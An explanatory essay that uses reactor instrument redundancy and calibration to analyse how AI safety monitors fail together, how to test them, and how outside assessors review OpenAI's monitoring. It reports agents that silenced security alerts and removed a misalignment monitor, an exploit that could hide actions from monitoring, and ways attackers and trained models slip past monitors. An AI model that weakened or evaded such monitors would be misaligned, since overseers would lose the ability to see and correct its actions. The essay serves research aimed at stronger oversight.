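Spare channels work well in a reactor because random faults, such as a worn component, seldom affect two channels at once. Software does not wear out, so its faults are mistakes in design. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of redundant hardware does not automatically extend to software. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method depends on the versions failing independently.

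*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version went through a million automated tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that each version was extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Ganssle, the editor of *The Embedded Muse*, quotes the result as a rejection of independence at the 99% confidence level for the particular problem the experimenters had set. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of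 the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Programmers who never speak to each other can still make mistakes on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each programmer's version of a program fails on a random half of those and on nothing else, so it fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If these failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. The mildly worded requests that seven monitors all missed were hard inputs of this kind.

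An attacker who has learned which inputs are hard can make this worse by sending only those. In this example, the pair would then fail on 25% of them.

Engineers often describe shared faults with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a common cause that disables all the similar components together, and that the rest are independent. If each of *k* parallel channels has a probability *q* of failing, then

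probability that all fail ≈ β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]^*k*

The table uses the 1% failure rate from the earlier example of reactor channels.

| Channels in parallel | All fail, if β is 0 | All fail, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

With a β of 10%, the second channel helps a lot, but the third and fourth add almost nothing, because adding similar channels cannot bring the failure rate below β*q*. At this limit, engineers gain more by reducing β, for example by giving each channel its own power supply, than by adding channels.

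AI monitors can have a much higher β than physical sensors. Yang's two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of bad actions and both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a β of about 47%. If the β model holds, adding more judges of the same kind would still leave about 4.9% of bad actions undetected. The β between the pattern-matching rules and one of those judges was close to zero.

That last result supports the usual reply to Knight and Leveson, that different versions are worth having even when their failures are not independent. University of Washington's *Probably not*, a lecture slide, suggests that the benefit may be additive instead of multiplicative. In the example of hard inputs, a second version halves the failures, whereas independence would have divided them by 200. Halving the number of biological weapons cases that a monitor misses could easily justify paying for a second monitor.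 The gain should be largest when the monitors really differ, above all in the evidence they read.

Showing that two monitors fail independently is harder than building them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. The same problem arises for AI monitors at much higher failure rates. If two monitors each miss 1% of harmful cases and fail independently, both will miss one case in 10,000. Confirming that rate would take roughly 30,000 harmful test cases with no joint misses, but Karne's largest shared test had 647 requests.

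Cross-checks between monitors are still useful, but disagreement is more informative than agreement. If one monitor flags a session and the other clears it, at least one is wrong, regardless of which faults they share. These sessions are good candidates for human review. When both clear a session, the value of their agreement depends on β.

### Calibration against a known source

When engineers adjust a reactor's detectors to match the plant's heat output, a correction at one power level also improves the readings at levels nobody has checked, because the readings are proportional to the flux. No similar law connects a monitor's recall on phishing emails with its recall on stolen credentials, so a developer has to test each kind of behaviour separately.

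Planted test cases are the closest equivalent to the known source used to test a physical sensor. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* recommends tasks in which researchers can tell for certain whether the failure is present. In one common design, researchers give an agent an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then check whether the monitor notices the side task. They know the right answer and can produce as many cases as they like. However, an agent that follows an instruction to misbehave may leave different evidence from one that misbehaves on its own.

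This method works for actions but does not work well for intentions. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post on the difficulty of evaluating such monitors, argues that human labels are the best available reference for intentional misalignment. When testers remove the scheming from an agent's reasoning to fool the classifier, people can no longer agree that the transcript shows bad intent. This makes a monitor's score hard to interpret in the cases where the monitor is most likely to fail.

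Replays of real incidents are realistic because the agents misbehaved without being asked. But there are few such incidents, and developers have usually studied them closely, as OpenAI had before it replayed the July breach. OpenAI also takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them. For agents, another language model simulates the software tools' responses, based on recorded ones. This method covers a much wider range of work than replaying incidents, but nobody knows in advance which continuations are harmful, and mistakes in the simulated responses can reveal to the model that the setting is artificial.

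All of these methods mostly test for failures that somebody already knows about. OpenAI often builds its fixed tests after it has identified a failure, so the tests show whether that failure has returned. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the harmful cases in a test set, but a fifth of real harm is of kinds the set leaves out, and the monitor catches only 30% of that. Its true recall is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82

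A test set ten times larger, with more cases of the same kinds, would give a more precise estimate of the 95% but no information about the 30%. Reactor operators do not have this problem because there is only one kind of flux to measure.

A test can also miss things because of its format. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic called, in a November 2026 paper, for tests that follow a conversation as it develops, because a model's answers to isolated prompts can be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use. Tests of monitors can have the same weakness, since some monitors that do well on short agent sessions fail on long ones.

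### Checks by outsiders

People outside the company can look for kinds of failure its staff did not think of. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) adds that measuring monitors is useful in practice because the results could help people decide how much monitoring, and what kind, a powerful agent needs to be used safely.

In November 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) set out Apollo Research's proposal for testing a developer's monitors from inside the company. The evaluators would check six claims about whether the company would notice an agent that subverted its monitors and disclose the incident appropriately. The first, coverage, is that monitors run in every setting where the company uses its models internally. The second, capability, is that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which an AI system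 operates inside the company but outside the company's control. The third is that the monitors themselves can be trusted, which matters because developers often build them from their own internal models. The proposal does not cover sandboxes or other ways of limiting damage.

Separating the claims is useful because a developer can do well on one and badly on another. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, METR estimated that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used the Responses API with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). If harmful sessions were spread evenly across all traffic from these agents, a monitor with 90% recall that read all the eligible traffic would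 have caught 68% to 85% of the harmful sessions.

The evaluators also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for Codex agents to act with their users' full permissions. A test set built from earlier incidents would probably have missed both. But the check was limited. According to The Straits Times, each organisation sent one researcher, and they agreed to publish only a broad summary while OpenAI received the full 61-page report. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

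A larger programme followed in November, with staff from four outside organisations as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal Slack. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

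Von Arx's point about employees matters for calibration. Before the July breach, the first warning signs had reached only one internal team. An assessor who reads only the monitors' output is checking one instrument against itself, whereas talking to that team would have provided separate evidence.

Outside reviewers also need reliable tools. Evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident used other AI agents to search for harmful actions. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, note that the evaluators acknowledged this approach's limitations and biases, and that such tools need evaluation themselves. Human reviewers are also part of the monitoring system. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how they judge the activity that monitors flag and decide how to respond. If reviewers dismiss real alarms, the recall of the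 whole system falls, and a test of the monitor alone would not reveal this loss.

Regulators have no better reference. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but Gauci (2026) points out in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* that there is no standard method for detecting when such a system's performance has drifted.

### When the thing measured responds

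A neutron detector absorbs a few neutrons and leaves the rest unchanged. An AI monitor can change the behaviour it measures in several ways. The simplest, which involves no deception, is through training, because developers often train a model on the failures their monitors find. Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful sessions a month and a monitor flags 900. Training the model on those 900 removes 95% of the behaviour the monitor can detect and none of the rest.

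| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 900 | 45 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 90% | 31% |

Harmful sessions have fallen by 86%, which is a real improvement, but flags have fallen by 95%, so the monitor's record exaggerates the gain. The monitor now misses more than two-thirds of the remaining harm, although nobody has changed it and the model has not learned to hide anything. If training also teaches the model to avoid leaving evidence, the missed sessions will increase. A second monitor whose flags the developer never uses for training would show the difference.

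Users also respond to being monitored. Someone whose request is blocked can reword it, and each refusal reveals a little about where the threshold is. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that future queries resemble past ones and that attackers do not adapt, and they say that both assumptions can fail. A monitor's recall is therefore likely to fall after it is tested. Monitoring may also deter users who expect to be caught, whereas a neutron detector cannot deter neutrons. If the number of flags falls, a developer cannot tell from the count alone whether users have given up or found a way past the monitor.

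Physical detectors lose sensitivity gradually and for known reasons, so engineers can recalibrate them on a schedule. A text monitor can lose much of its recall when the developer releases a new model whose written reasoning reveals less. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effects and limits as poorly understood.

Unlike the neutrons in a reactor, some AI agents can change the systems that monitor them. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the two October cases in which agents weakened monitoring in the code they were working on. A developer could build an interlock like the one on a reactor's low-range trips, but it would protect the monitor only if the agent had no permission to change the interlock.
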